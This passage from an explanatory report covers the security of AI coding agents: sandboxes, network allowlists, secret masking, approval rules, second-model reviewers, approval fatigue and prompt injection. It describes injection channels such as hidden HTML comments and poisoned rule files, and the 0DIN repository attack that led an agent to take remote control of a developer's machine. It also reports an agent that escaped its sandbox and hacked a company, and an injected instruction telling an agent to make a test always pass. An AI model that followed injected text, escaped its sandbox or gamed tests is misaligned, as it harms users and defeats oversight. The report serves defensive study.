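| OpenClaw | None | Runs commands directly on the machine |

Aider and Mistral Vibe had no sandbox either, which makes five of the eleven systems in the audit. In April, Barbaste and colleagues noticed that the two largest systems in their study were also the two with sandboxes for all three major operating systems. That pattern did not hold in the larger July sample. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000, but neither includes its own isolation. Their developers focused on other safeguards instead, such as checking commands before they run.

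The word "sandbox" in a product's code can mislead. In OpenCode, it refers to Git worktrees, which are separate working copies of a project. Worktrees keep two agents from editing the same copy, but they don't stop a command from reaching the rest of the disk.

A sandbox may not contain the agent running inside it. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* that researchers found flaws in the sandboxes of several leading coding agents.

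### Should isolation be mandatory?

The developers of OpenHands designed its first version, V0, around containers, but the documentation also described a way to run it without Docker in controlled settings such as automated test systems. Wang and colleagues' description of V0's sandbox as mandatory is therefore slightly too strong.

V1 reverses this and makes isolation optional, partly because many MCP tools are designed to run on the user's own machine, with direct access to files, credentials and the code editor. When these tools run inside a container, the user has to provide each of these separately. Wang and colleagues also wanted to stop the agent and its tools from losing contact, a common cause of V0's errors.

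The reliability argument against sandboxes is weaker than it looks, because V1 became more reliable by having the agent and its tools share a process, which they can also do inside a container. The drawback is that the agent then calls the model from inside the container, so it presumably needs a model key there, close to the commands it runs. V0 ran the agent outside the container.

Wang and colleagues say that optional isolation preserves flexibility "without sacrificing safety". That holds for people who turn isolation on, but everyone else gets the default, which differs between OpenHands products. The software kit and Agent Canvas run directly on the machine by default, while the OpenHands guide to its Docker sandbox describes Docker as the default and recommends it for most users.

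Pi's developers give a security reason for not shipping a sandbox. In documentation quoted by Barbaste and colleagues, they warn that a partial sandbox inside the harness "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Someone who trusts a weak sandbox may give the agent work they would otherwise have withheld. Pi does prompt users to say whether they trust a project before loading its extensions and skills, but the developers say this is not a sandbox.

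This is a good argument against partial protections, but a weaker one against a sandbox that the kernel enforces, such as the one in Codex CLI. Pi's approach also works only if users set up their own protection. Its users are programmers who like to assemble their own tools, so they may be unusually willing to do this.

A sandbox that is on by default, but makes it easy to allow access to a particular folder, seems the better choice for a program that people install on their everyday computer. For a software library, or a job that already runs on a disposable machine, a second sandbox may cause trouble and add little benefit.

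### How many people use a sandbox

Prasakis surveyed 80 people while developing SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38.2 percent) were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped, and 35 had never used one.

Prasakis recruited people for this informal online survey through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech's online forums and chat channels. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects actual use to be well below 38 percent.

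The survey may also have undercounted sandbox users. Seven of the 35 people who said they had never used a sandbox said the one built into their agent was enough. Counting them would raise the total to 33 of 68, or just under half. The sample is too small and unrepresentative to give a reliable figure, but it suggests that going without a sandbox is common even among people who know about security.

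Among those who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered using one, 11 didn't know of a good option and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. A sandbox that is on by default would reach the first two groups.

Of the 33 current and former users, eight said they had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, eight had trouble with networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Nine of the current users reported no significant difficulties.

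SideKernel is designed to remove these obstacles. For example, it shares the current folder automatically, copies in the user's Claude Code settings and lets the browser outside the sandbox reach a web server inside it. Prasakis tested it against four similar products on 23 tasks drawn from the survey. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Prasakis designed both the product and the tests, so the result mostly shows which features each product has.

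### Data inside the sandbox

Even when a microVM protects the host almost perfectly, the agent can still read, change or delete the user's project, because the project has to be inside the sandbox.

Prasakis distinguishes the boundary between the sandbox and the host, which protects the rest of the computer, from the boundary between the sandbox and the outside world, which protects the data inside from being sent out. Strengthening the boundary with the host does not make it any harder to send that data out.

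By default, Docker Sandboxes mounts folders from the host and gives the agent the actual files, so a change on either side appears on the other at once. The user can watch the edits in an ordinary editor, but if the agent deletes the online shop's source code, the code disappears from the user's disk too.

Docker's clone mode mounts the original project read-only and gives the agent a private copy to work on inside the sandbox. The user can then fetch the changes with Git. A bad edit or deletion affects only the copy, but the agent can still read everything in the original, including confidential files such as a customer list someone saved in the project folder.

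The safest mount is therefore a small one. Sharing only the shop's folder exposes much less than sharing the user's whole home directory, which may contain other projects and private keys. The sandbox also has to check that a mount still leads to the same place, because a saved path can later point to a different folder, for instance after someone replaces the original with a link. According to Docker's November release notes (2026), version 0.54.0 will not start with a mount whose source has changed in this way.

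The agent's work eventually has to leave the sandbox. If the user runs the new code directly on the host, it runs with the user's permissions. Running the tests inside the sandbox first limits the damage from any bad change the tests reveal, but the code can behave differently outside.

### Outbound allowlists

An outbound allowlist is the set of network addresses that programs in the sandbox may contact. To add a payment method to the shop, for example, the agent needs access to the package registry (a public store of software libraries), the payment company's documentation and perhaps the model's own service. The sandbox can allow these three and block the rest.

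Limiting an agent to sites the user has listed makes it much harder for the agent to send private files to an unknown server. It also causes routine failures, because installing one library may require downloads from several sites that the user didn't think to list. Users who run into too many of these failures may allow access to every site.

Allowing an address can also permit too much. Wang and Zheng note that a program allowed to contact OpenAI's service may be able to reach other destinations at the same IP address. A code-hosting site that serves documentation may also accept uploads. More precise rules can specify the type of request and the path on the site, so an agent can download a library but not upload a file. Most web traffic is encrypted, though, so a proxy has to decrypt a request to check these details. The programs in the sandbox must then trust a special certificate, which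 takes extra setup and lets the proxy read everything they send.

An allowlist also has to cover every kind of traffic. Docker's allowlist once covered web connections but not the lookups that turn a site's name into a numeric address, so data could still leave the sandbox. Docker has fixed the problem, which is listed as *CVE-2026-12039* in OSV, a public database of software flaws.

Network access can change during a task. Installing the shop's libraries requires a connection, but running its tests often doesn't. Sandlock lets the harness withdraw access between these stages. SideKernel has a simpler switch that blocks all outside traffic except to Claude's service. The user must approve turning the connection back on.

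Sandlock can also split a job into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private sales data without any network access and pass a summary to a second stage that can go online but can't open the original file. The first stage still determines what goes into the summary, so a person has to check that it doesn't contain the data the split was meant to protect.

A capable agent may find a way around network limits by itself. Prasakis cites an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During a model evaluation, an agent escaped its sandbox by exploiting a chain of vulnerabilities, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

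### Secrets the agent doesn't need to see

Programs use secrets such as API keys and passwords to prove that they are allowed to access a service. Developers often keep them in a file called `.env` in the project folder, so mounting that folder in a sandbox puts the secrets there too.

A Docker blog post describes how an agent can accidentally expose such a key. When asked to connect the project to a service, the agent reads `.env` to find the key's name. This puts the key itself in the model's context, and the agent may then copy it into a configuration file or a test.

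The same post cites a report by the security company GitGuardian, which found about 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34 percent more than the year before. The leak rate in AI-assisted code was about twice the overall rate. That doesn't show that agents caused the difference, because people who use them may be less experienced or work faster. Docker sells a product meant to prevent such leaks.

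The first precaution is to keep credentials out of anything the model reads. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* guide advises developers to supply them when the program runs, and never to put them in prompts, task files or generated results.

Gemini CLI also scrubs the environment, the set of named values that a command inherits from the program that started it. Before each command, it removes variables whose names contain words such as TOKEN, SECRET or KEY, or whose values look like GitHub tokens. This prevents a command from receiving a key just because the user had it loaded. Name patterns are imprecise, so a password in `SHOP_LOGIN` might survive, while a test that needs `PAYMENT_KEY` would fail. Scrubbing also doesn't protect keys stored in files.

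OpenHands lets a model test payment code without reading the payment key. The terminal tool looks up the value of `PAYMENT_KEY` only when a command mentions it, then makes the value available to that command. If the value appears in the output, OpenHands replaces it with `<secret-hidden>` before the output reaches the model.

Masking protects the model's context, but the command still receives the real key. A faulty program could write it to a log file or send it to the wrong server. Masking that searches for the exact value would also miss a key that the program converted to another format before printing.

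#### A key the agent can use but not read

Docker Sandboxes goes further by keeping the real key outside the sandbox. DZone, a site for software developers, describes how this works for an agent that uses Anthropic's models:

1. The agent sends its request from inside the sandbox without the real key.
2. A proxy on the host receives the request and adds the key.
3. The proxy forwards the request to Anthropic.
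4. The response goes back to the agent, which never receives the key.

The agent can search every file and variable in the sandbox without finding the key. SideKernel uses the same approach for Claude's credentials, except during a first login inside the sandbox. In that case, it moves the new credentials to the Mac's password store and deletes the copy in the sandbox.

Hiding the key doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. An agent stuck in a loop can still run up a large bill, and one with a powerful GitHub credential can still delete a repository if the proxy allows the request. Giving the key a spending limit and only the permissions the task requires reduces these risks.

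#### The 2026 Docker Sandboxes flaw

The proxy also has to send the key to the right place. On 30 November 2026, Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs reported a flaw in this part of Docker Sandboxes involving kits, which are packaged agent configurations that anyone can distribute. As Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* explains, a developer could approve a harmless kit once, and a later update could send the developer's real key to an attacker.

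Docker recorded the approved destinations at the start. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响OpenAI、GitHub等AI服务* (2026), a Chinese news report, later runs checked that the developer had approved the service, such as OpenAI, but not where the key was going. The log showed an ordinary permitted connection and didn't record that the proxy had added a key. The flaw affected 13 built-in services, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub.

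So the key could be stolen without entering the sandbox. The microVM's separate kernel did not prevent this, because the proxy on the host sent the key out.

Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released the same day. The proxy now adds a key only for a destination that the developer has approved, and it treats an approval with no recorded destination as missing. Docker had introduced a similar rule for users' custom secrets four weeks earlier, in version 0.51.0, but that rule did not cover built-in services.

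SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to upgrade and review the approvals they have given. Anyone who sees suspicious activity should also replace their keys, since upgrading doesn't invalidate a key that has already leaked.

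## Permission rules and human approval

A sandbox can't check whether an action it permits is a good idea. If an agent is allowed to edit the online shop's project folder, it can also delete the product photos stored there. An approval policy adds a check before each action that determines whether the harness runs it, asks a person to approve it or blocks it.

Suppose the agent is repairing a failed build of the shop and proposes the command `make clean`. The command looks harmless because programmers usually use it to delete temporary files. But `make` runs the instructions in a project file called the Makefile, and in this invented project those instructions also delete the product photos.

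### One command in OpenHands

OpenHands uses two components to determine whether an action needs a person's approval. A SecurityAnalyzer rates the action's risk as low, medium, high or unknown, and a ConfirmationPolicy determines whether that rating requires approval. A developer can make the agent more cautious without changing how it rates risk, but has to set up both components, because adding an analyzer alone doesn't change when approval is required.

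The policy can require approval for every action, for none, or only for risky ones. The third option has a default threshold of high, and OpenHands' *Security* gives these examples for each rating:

| Rating | Examples | Response at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading, listing or searching files | Runs |
| Medium | Editing or creating files, API calls | Runs |
| High | Deleting files, system commands, gaining extra privileges | Asks |
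| Unknown | Complex or ambiguous commands | Asks |

Lowering the threshold to medium would make the agent ask before every edit. Leaving it at high lets API calls run without approval, some of which may send private data to another company. A sample policy in the documentation addresses this by having the model rate any transfer of data to an outside service as high.

By default, the agent's own model rates the risk. The harness adds a required risk field to every tool that can change something, and the model fills it in as it writes the tool call. This needs no extra model call, but the model's mistakes about what a command does carry over into the rating. If the model mistakes `make clean` for a command that removes only temporary files, it will probably rate the risk low or medium, and the harness will run the command without asking for approval, deleting the photos.

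OpenHands also offers two analyzers that use fixed rules instead of a model. One looks for known dangerous text, such as `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The other looks for dangerous combinations, such as downloading a file and immediately running it. The rules for shell commands apply only to the text that will run, so an agent that lists a folder while reasoning that it should avoid `rm -rf` doesn't trigger them. A developer can combine several analyzers, and the highest rating counts. Barbaste and colleagues found that if an analyzer fails, its rating counts as high.

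Neither set of rules would flag `make clean`, because the command that deletes files is in the Makefile. Whether the user is asked to approve it then depends on how an analyzer rates commands it doesn't recognize. A sample analyzer in OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* rates everything outside its list as low risk. A rating of unknown would be safer, because the default policy then requires approval, but it would also produce many more approval requests.

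OpenHands' analyzers can't block an action outright. To block one, a developer has to add a hook, a separate check that runs before the tool. Hermes has built-in blocks for twelve kinds of catastrophic command, such as formatting a disk, and they apply even when the user has turned approvals off.

### Command rules in Codex and OpenCode

Codex CLI lets users write rules that match the beginning of a command. A rule for `git add` covers any command that starts with those two words. Each rule allows the command, asks the user to approve it, or forbids it, and if several rules match, the strictest applies. Users can include examples of commands that a rule should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rule.

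Matching only the beginning of a line would be dangerous if the line contained two commands, so Codex splits simple chains. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, permission for `git add` doesn't extend to `git add . && rm -rf /`, because Codex checks the second command separately. If the line contains variables, loops or other advanced features, Codex treats the whole script as one command, so the `git add` rule no longer matches.

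"Allow" here means that the command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt, so a rule that is too broad removes both protections.

OpenCode also splits a compound command into its parts and checks each one. If its scanner can't analyze the command safely, OpenCode returns an error and doesn't run it. The scanner also helps determine how much a person approves by choosing "Allow always". Choosing it for `git status --short` may save permission for every `git status` command in that project. In July, Barbaste and colleagues found a table of about 130 commands that sets how many words at the start of a command must match the approved one. It requires two for `git` but three for `npm run`, so approving `npm run build` wouldn't approve `npm run deploy`.

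This care matters only if the user has set OpenCode to ask for approval. By default, OpenCode now allows nearly everything and asks only before reading `.env` files, according to its *Permissions* documentation. In the version from the July audit, it also asked by default before accessing files outside the project.

Both systems can identify `make clean` exactly, but neither examines what the Makefile will do. A saved approval still applies after someone edits the Makefile, even though the command may have been harmless when the user approved it. Cancelling the approval whenever the Makefile changes would be safer. Limiting how long an approval lasts also helps. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an approval that covers a type of action only for the current session.

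### Modes and read-only planning

Gemini CLI users can also choose a mode for the whole session. In default mode, the agent can read files freely but asks before editing them or running shell commands. The autoEdit mode lets it edit without asking, and "yolo" mode automatically approves every action. Plan mode permits only reading and research.

A mode reflects how much the user trusts the agent and what kind of tool the agent is trying to use, but not what the particular command does. Running `make clean` would need the user's approval in default mode and no approval in yolo mode, whatever the Makefile contained. The level of risk can also change during a session. Someone might choose yolo mode for a long series of routine edits and still be in it when the agent reaches the script that publishes the shop.

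Google's *Policy engine* explains that an approval saved in autoEdit mode also applies in yolo mode, but not in the stricter default mode. If nobody is present to approve an action, the harness refuses it.

All four harnesses from model companies in the July audit have a read-only planning mode, which lets a person correct the agent's approach before the agent changes anything. This is easier than judging dozens of separate commands. Gemini CLI enforces the read-only limit through its permission rules, according to Google's *Plan Mode*.

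OpenCode's plan mode is supposed to ask before running a shell command, but the default rules in its current documentation let the command run without asking. A user who wants plan mode to be read-only should also restrict the shell.

### Review by a second model

Codex can send approval requests to a second model instead of a person. This reviewer is named Guardian in the source code, and the feature is named Auto-review in the user documentation. The reviewer, a separate agent, reads a shortened transcript and the proposed action, then approves or refuses the action according to a written policy. If the reviewer times out or returns a malformed answer, the action doesn't run.

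Unlike a command rule, the reviewer can take the user's request into account, such as when the user has asked for a folder to be deleted. The reviewer can also read files for context, although OpenAI's *Auto-review* says it rarely does. It could in principle open the Makefile and find the instruction that deletes the photos.

But Guardian reviews only actions that need permission to go beyond the sandbox. The photos are in a folder the agent can already change, so `make clean` runs without review.

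When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach or ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex interrupts the agent's turn. The user can approve one refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer in Claude Code's "auto mode" sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic didn't want a persuasive explanation, or text in a file, to sway the reviewer. In its tests, including this material made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

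The drawback is that the reviewer may lack facts it needs. It can evaluate a script the agent wrote during the session, because the script appears in a tool call, but it presumably has less information about a Makefile that was already in the project.

### False alarms and missed dangers

As an illustration, suppose an agent proposes 500 actions, 10 of which (2 percent) are dangerous. A reviewer that catches 90 percent of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones will catch 9 dangerous actions, miss 1 and flag about 25 safe ones. Of the roughly 34 actions flagged, 9 are dangerous.

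In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *r* the share of those that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of safe actions it flags, the share of alerts that are true is:

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here that is about 27 percent. If only 1 of the 500 actions were dangerous, the same reviewer would still raise about 26 alerts, and usually only one would be true. When dangerous actions are rare, the false-alarm rate largely determines how often the reviewer interrupts.

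Most published figures on these reviewers' accuracy come from the companies that make them. OpenAI's figures are in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) compared 22 specialized models and two general ones on 2,643 synthetic tool calls. Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells approval software.

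| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Caught | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode (Anthropic) | 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | 83% | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls |
| Claude Code auto mode (Anthropic) | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | 94.3% | As above |
| Codex Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | Synthetic actions beyond what the user wanted | 90.3% | 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox |
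| Jev 1.14 with detailed rules (Beno) | Synthetic violations of 28 rules | 98.2% | 4.8% of 252 clean actions |

The tests used different actions, so the table can't rank the reviewers. The first row is probably the closest to ordinary use because the dangerous actions were real. But its 17 percent miss rate comes from only about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

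Anthropic's reviewer first runs a quick check on tool calls, then reasons at greater length about each one it flagged. Adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 percent of ordinary tool calls, but raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent on the 52 real actions that should have been flagged.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

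Trębacz and colleagues also report that Auto-review stopped 99.3 percent of synthetic prompt-injection cases across three kinds of attack. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the rate to 90.2 percent, although they consider most of the additional misses too minor to need blocking.

Better rules can improve a reviewer without changing its model. When Beno gave the models examples of what each rule did and didn't cover, Jev 1.14 caught 98.2 percent of violations, up from 89.3 percent, and needless interruptions fell from 30.6 to 4.8 percent. All 23 models available for the comparison caught more violations. Beno found similar gains for most models on 16 scenarios written afterwards, which makes it less likely that the rules were just fitted to the original test.

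### Approval fatigue

If people see too many routine prompts, they may start approving them without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. The company's earlier article gave 93 percent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 98 percent of the actions in the illustrative run above. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid software testers is better evidence of carelessness. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89 percent.

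The testers approved 800 commands that auto mode blocked, and blocked only six that it allowed. Stopping every command that either one blocked would therefore have caught 943, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

The testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The drop may mean that repeated prompts wear down attention, but the people who saw more prompts may also have differed in other ways. None of the testers' own files were at stake in the test environment, so developers may be more careful in real projects. Even so, the low rate early in a session suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. Some testers may not have understood the commands.

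Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and that 62 percent of users have at some point used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands. Rules that allow any Python program are common and permit almost anything, because a Python program can start other commands. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI.

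Anthropic's auto mode ignores such broad rules, so the commands still go to the reviewer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and another model graded the harm.

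### Fewer and better questions

The evidence on fatigue is a reason to ask people for approval less often, but that doesn't require handing every decision to a model. A sandbox can first remove most of the approval requests. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. At that rate, a person would face 36 requests in a run of 500 actions.

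Auto-review then handled the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. The agent found another way in four of the seven refused cases, and the other three were left for a person to decide. OpenAI describes the snapshot as illustrative and notes that the numbers depend on the setup. The numbers also don't measure how many of the approvals were mistakes.

OpenAI advises users who get too many requests to adjust the sandbox's limits before making the reviewer less strict. They can add a specific scratch folder or allow a specific command, such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests. Anthropic considers sandboxes high-maintenance because this takes some work for each project. Even a rule as narrow as allowing `cargo test` lets the project's test code run outside the sandbox.

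People seem to pay more attention when asked to approve a plan than when asked to approve a single action. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. They probably reject many of those plans because they disagree with the approach, not because they see danger, but the rejections suggest that people read plans.

Individual approval prompts can also be clearer. OpenHands' example program shows the model's summary of an action, followed by at most the first 100 characters of the action, so someone could approve a long command without seeing how it ends. A better prompt would show the whole command and, where the harness can work them out, the files it will change. For `make clean`, it could show the relevant lines of the Makefile.

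Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. That seems right even if a model notices more of the dangerous commands, because the model reviewer's typical mistake was to misread what the user had agreed to. The user can clarify this if asked before the action, and not after 50 routine questions.

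## Hostile instructions hidden in what the agent reads

A prompt injection is text from an outsider that the model reads as data but follows as an instruction. The outsider therefore partly determines what action the model proposes, before any approval rules apply.

### One stream of text

Suppose a user asks the agent to update the online shop's payment library. Among the installation steps in the library's documentation, the agent finds an instruction for AI assistants to mention penguins in their summaries. The agent updates the library correctly, then adds a remark about penguins to its report. The remark does no harm, but someone other than the user has changed what the agent did.

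The harness sends the model its standing instructions, the user's request and the documentation as one sequence of tokens. Labels show where each part begins, and model companies train their models to give a user's request more weight than a web page. But the labels are tokens too, and any token can influence what the model writes next. Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that a language model has no reliable mechanism for keeping commands and data apart. A database, by contrast, can receive them separately, so that nothing in the data runs as a command.

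Ignoring every instruction in the data wouldn't work either, because the agent needs many of them. An installation guide lists commands to run, a bug report gives steps to reproduce the bug, and an error message often suggests a fix. A hostile line that looks like one more installation step is much harder to spot than the penguin line, which has nothing to do with the task.

### Where outside text gets in

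| Channel | Who can write to it | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Repository files | Anyone whose changes the project accepts, or who takes over a contributor's account | The agent opens them, or the harness loads them at the start |
| Issues and comments | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | The agent sorts, answers or fixes an issue |
| Package documentation | The package's developers | The agent looks up how to use a library |
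| Web pages | Anyone who can publish a page or post on one | The agent searches, fetches or browses |
| Tool output | Whoever controls the program or data behind the tool | The harness returns it after each call |
| Error messages | The author of the program that failed | The agent reads them to find out what went wrong |

Some of this text arrives without the agent choosing to read it. Barbaste and colleagues found that coding harnesses automatically discover and load a project's Markdown context files. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) studies such files as an attack channel across eight agent frameworks and 13 models.

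An agent may read text that a person doesn't see. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, which are notes inside a page's source, but an agent that reads the raw text of an issue receives them. A maintainer can therefore approve an ordinary-looking bug report that contains a hidden message for the agent. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes the same problem on Microsoft's development platform, where hidden text could lead an agent to access sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

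Web pages pose a further problem because the agent often chooses which ones to read. Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* notes that many coding agents readily follow links, so a harmless page can lead them to a hostile one.

### The 0DIN repository demonstration

In June 2026, researchers from Mozilla's 0DIN security program showed how an attack could combine several of these channels. They prepared a GitHub repository with no malicious code and had Claude Code run a routine setup. They had designed one package to fail during installation. According to Open Source For You, the attack relied on the agent trying to fix errors by itself. While trying to repair the setup, the agent fetched and ran code from outside the repository, which gave the researchers remote control of the developer's machine.

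eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) lists stolen credentials among the possible consequences. Scanning the repository beforehand wouldn't have found the harmful code, because it wasn't there yet. Running the setup in a sandbox without the developer's credentials would have limited the damage, and blocking unknown network addresses could have prevented the download.

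OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), a record in a public database of AI incidents, describes a demonstration by researchers, though its title could suggest that attackers had compromised real developers. The demonstration doesn't show how often such an attack would work.

### Three conditions for stealing data

An injection can steal data only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text and has some way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft but also limits what the agent can do.

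| Condition | Settings that remove it | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | A container or other sandbox with only a public project mounted, no stored credentials, a browser session without logins | Use private services, real customer data or the user's other projects |
| Exposure to untrusted text | Web and browser tools turned off, no issues or comments from outsiders, only reviewed packages | Read current documentation, handle public bug reports, work on unfamiliar code |
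| A way to send data out | Network access turned off or limited to a short allowlist, no permission to post or push | Install most packages, browse, open pull requests |

The first condition, access to private data, is often the hardest to remove, because in a company that data may be the source code the agent is working on. Some platforms also run the agent without a sandbox by default, so it starts with access to whatever the user can read.

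The third is easier to remove for part of a job, for instance by cutting the network connection once packages are installed. The user also has to consider every way the agent can send data out. An agent that can't browse but can comment on a public issue could still publish a secret there.

None of this prevents sabotage, which requires only that the agent read untrusted text and have permission to change something. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a public competition, describes a coding scenario in which a project's documentation included a fake contributor task telling the agent to change a test so that it always passes. The project loses a check that might have caught a bug, even though no data leaves the computer.

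### From AgentDojo to tests on coding agents

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, puts hostile instructions in the results an agent gets from its tools in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, travel and banking. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41.5 percent of these attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence. For this one model, the rate ranged from 23.6 percent in the workspace to 92.4 percent in Slack. AgentDojo has no software projects, so it is weak evidence about coding agents.

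In August 2025, the researcher Johann Rehberger published one report a day on these flaws in coding tools, covering Codex, OpenHands, Claude Code and several others (Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*). Nakibly and Babo cite a 2025 study in which poisoned rule files hijacked AI code editors in up to 84 percent of attempts.

Three studies from 2026 tested open harnesses on programming tasks:

- Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, added a harmful command to the descriptions of 85 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and presented it as an important setup step.
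- Hu and colleagues added instructions to 232 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite. The instructions asked the agent to delete a file or write a code word to a new one.
- Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted code in 20 real repositories that would send out a secret if the agent ran it. They asked agents to install each project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature.

The table shows the results without an added defence.

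| Study | Harness and model | Runs | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joos and Pradel | mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna | 85 | 97.6% | 72.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | SWE-agent, GPT-5.2 | 232 | 97.0% | 61.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 641 | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 636 | 7.7% | 20.6% |

The two highest rates come from tests that put the hostile text in the task description, where the user's instructions normally appear. This can happen in practice if a program automatically turns public issues into tasks, but these rates are a poor guide to what happens when the agent reads a hostile line in a file. The agents solved most of the tasks despite the attacks, so a user who checked only whether the bug was fixed would often notice nothing wrong.

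OpenCode's lower attack success rate doesn't prove that it is a safer harness than Codex CLI. It also completed fewer tasks, and an agent that does less has fewer chances to run the planted code. In the main Codex experiment, very short user prompts also lowered attack success, from 25.8 to 20.5 percent. In the example the researchers examined, the agent ran fewer tests and stopped before it reached the harmful one. The completion figures are also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 64.3 percent for the Codex runs instead of 36.8.

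Across the 1,920 Codex runs in the main experiment, attacks succeeded much more often when the user asked the agent to run the tests (45.5 percent) than when the user asked for a bug fix (8.6 percent). An agent told to run the tests treats the test files as something to execute, and it warned the user in only 9.4 percent of those runs. The problem goes beyond prompt injection, because a model that never obeyed instructions in untrusted text could still run malicious code, as a human developer could.

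*AutoRedClaw* (2026) includes a smaller test that placed hostile instructions in emails, files and web pages. The attacks succeeded in 7 of 30 cases with Codex and 5 of 30 with Claude Code, a difference of only two cases. Claude Code's useful work suffered substantially.

#### Attacks on public projects

Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from 2026, for hidden prompt injections. They found 43, or about one in 3.3 million. The count excludes visible injections, so the real number is higher.

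The attackers seem to have chosen their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a specific agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts new issues, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields. The most common goal, in 19 cases, was to steal secrets. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, but a project can't tell whether a successful attack was a test or a theft.

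Nakibly and Babo then gave the 43 texts to five models acting as the targeted agents, with simulated tools. Four models carried out none of the hostile instructions. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out eight, or 19 percent. The same model followed nearly every injection in Joos and Pradel's test, which suggests that the position and wording of the text matter a lot. Luna was the smallest and fastest of the five, and a project might well choose such a model to read every new issue. The replay recorded only each model's first response, so it could have missed attacks that take several steps.

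### Why a low rate still matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. An attacker can reach 100 attempts with little effort, because many agents may read a single hostile issue or package. The text also tends to stay online. When Nakibly and Babo checked in November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, some of them in issues that the maintainers had closed.

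The 63 percent figure illustrates how small risks add up, but it isn't a forecast, because real attempts aren't independent. Agents with the same model and harness tend to react to the same text in similar ways. If an injection always works on one agent in 100 and never on the others, trying it 100 times on one randomly chosen agent still has only a 1 percent chance of success. An attacker can also rewrite the text after each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to work, while defenders may block a text after the first report.

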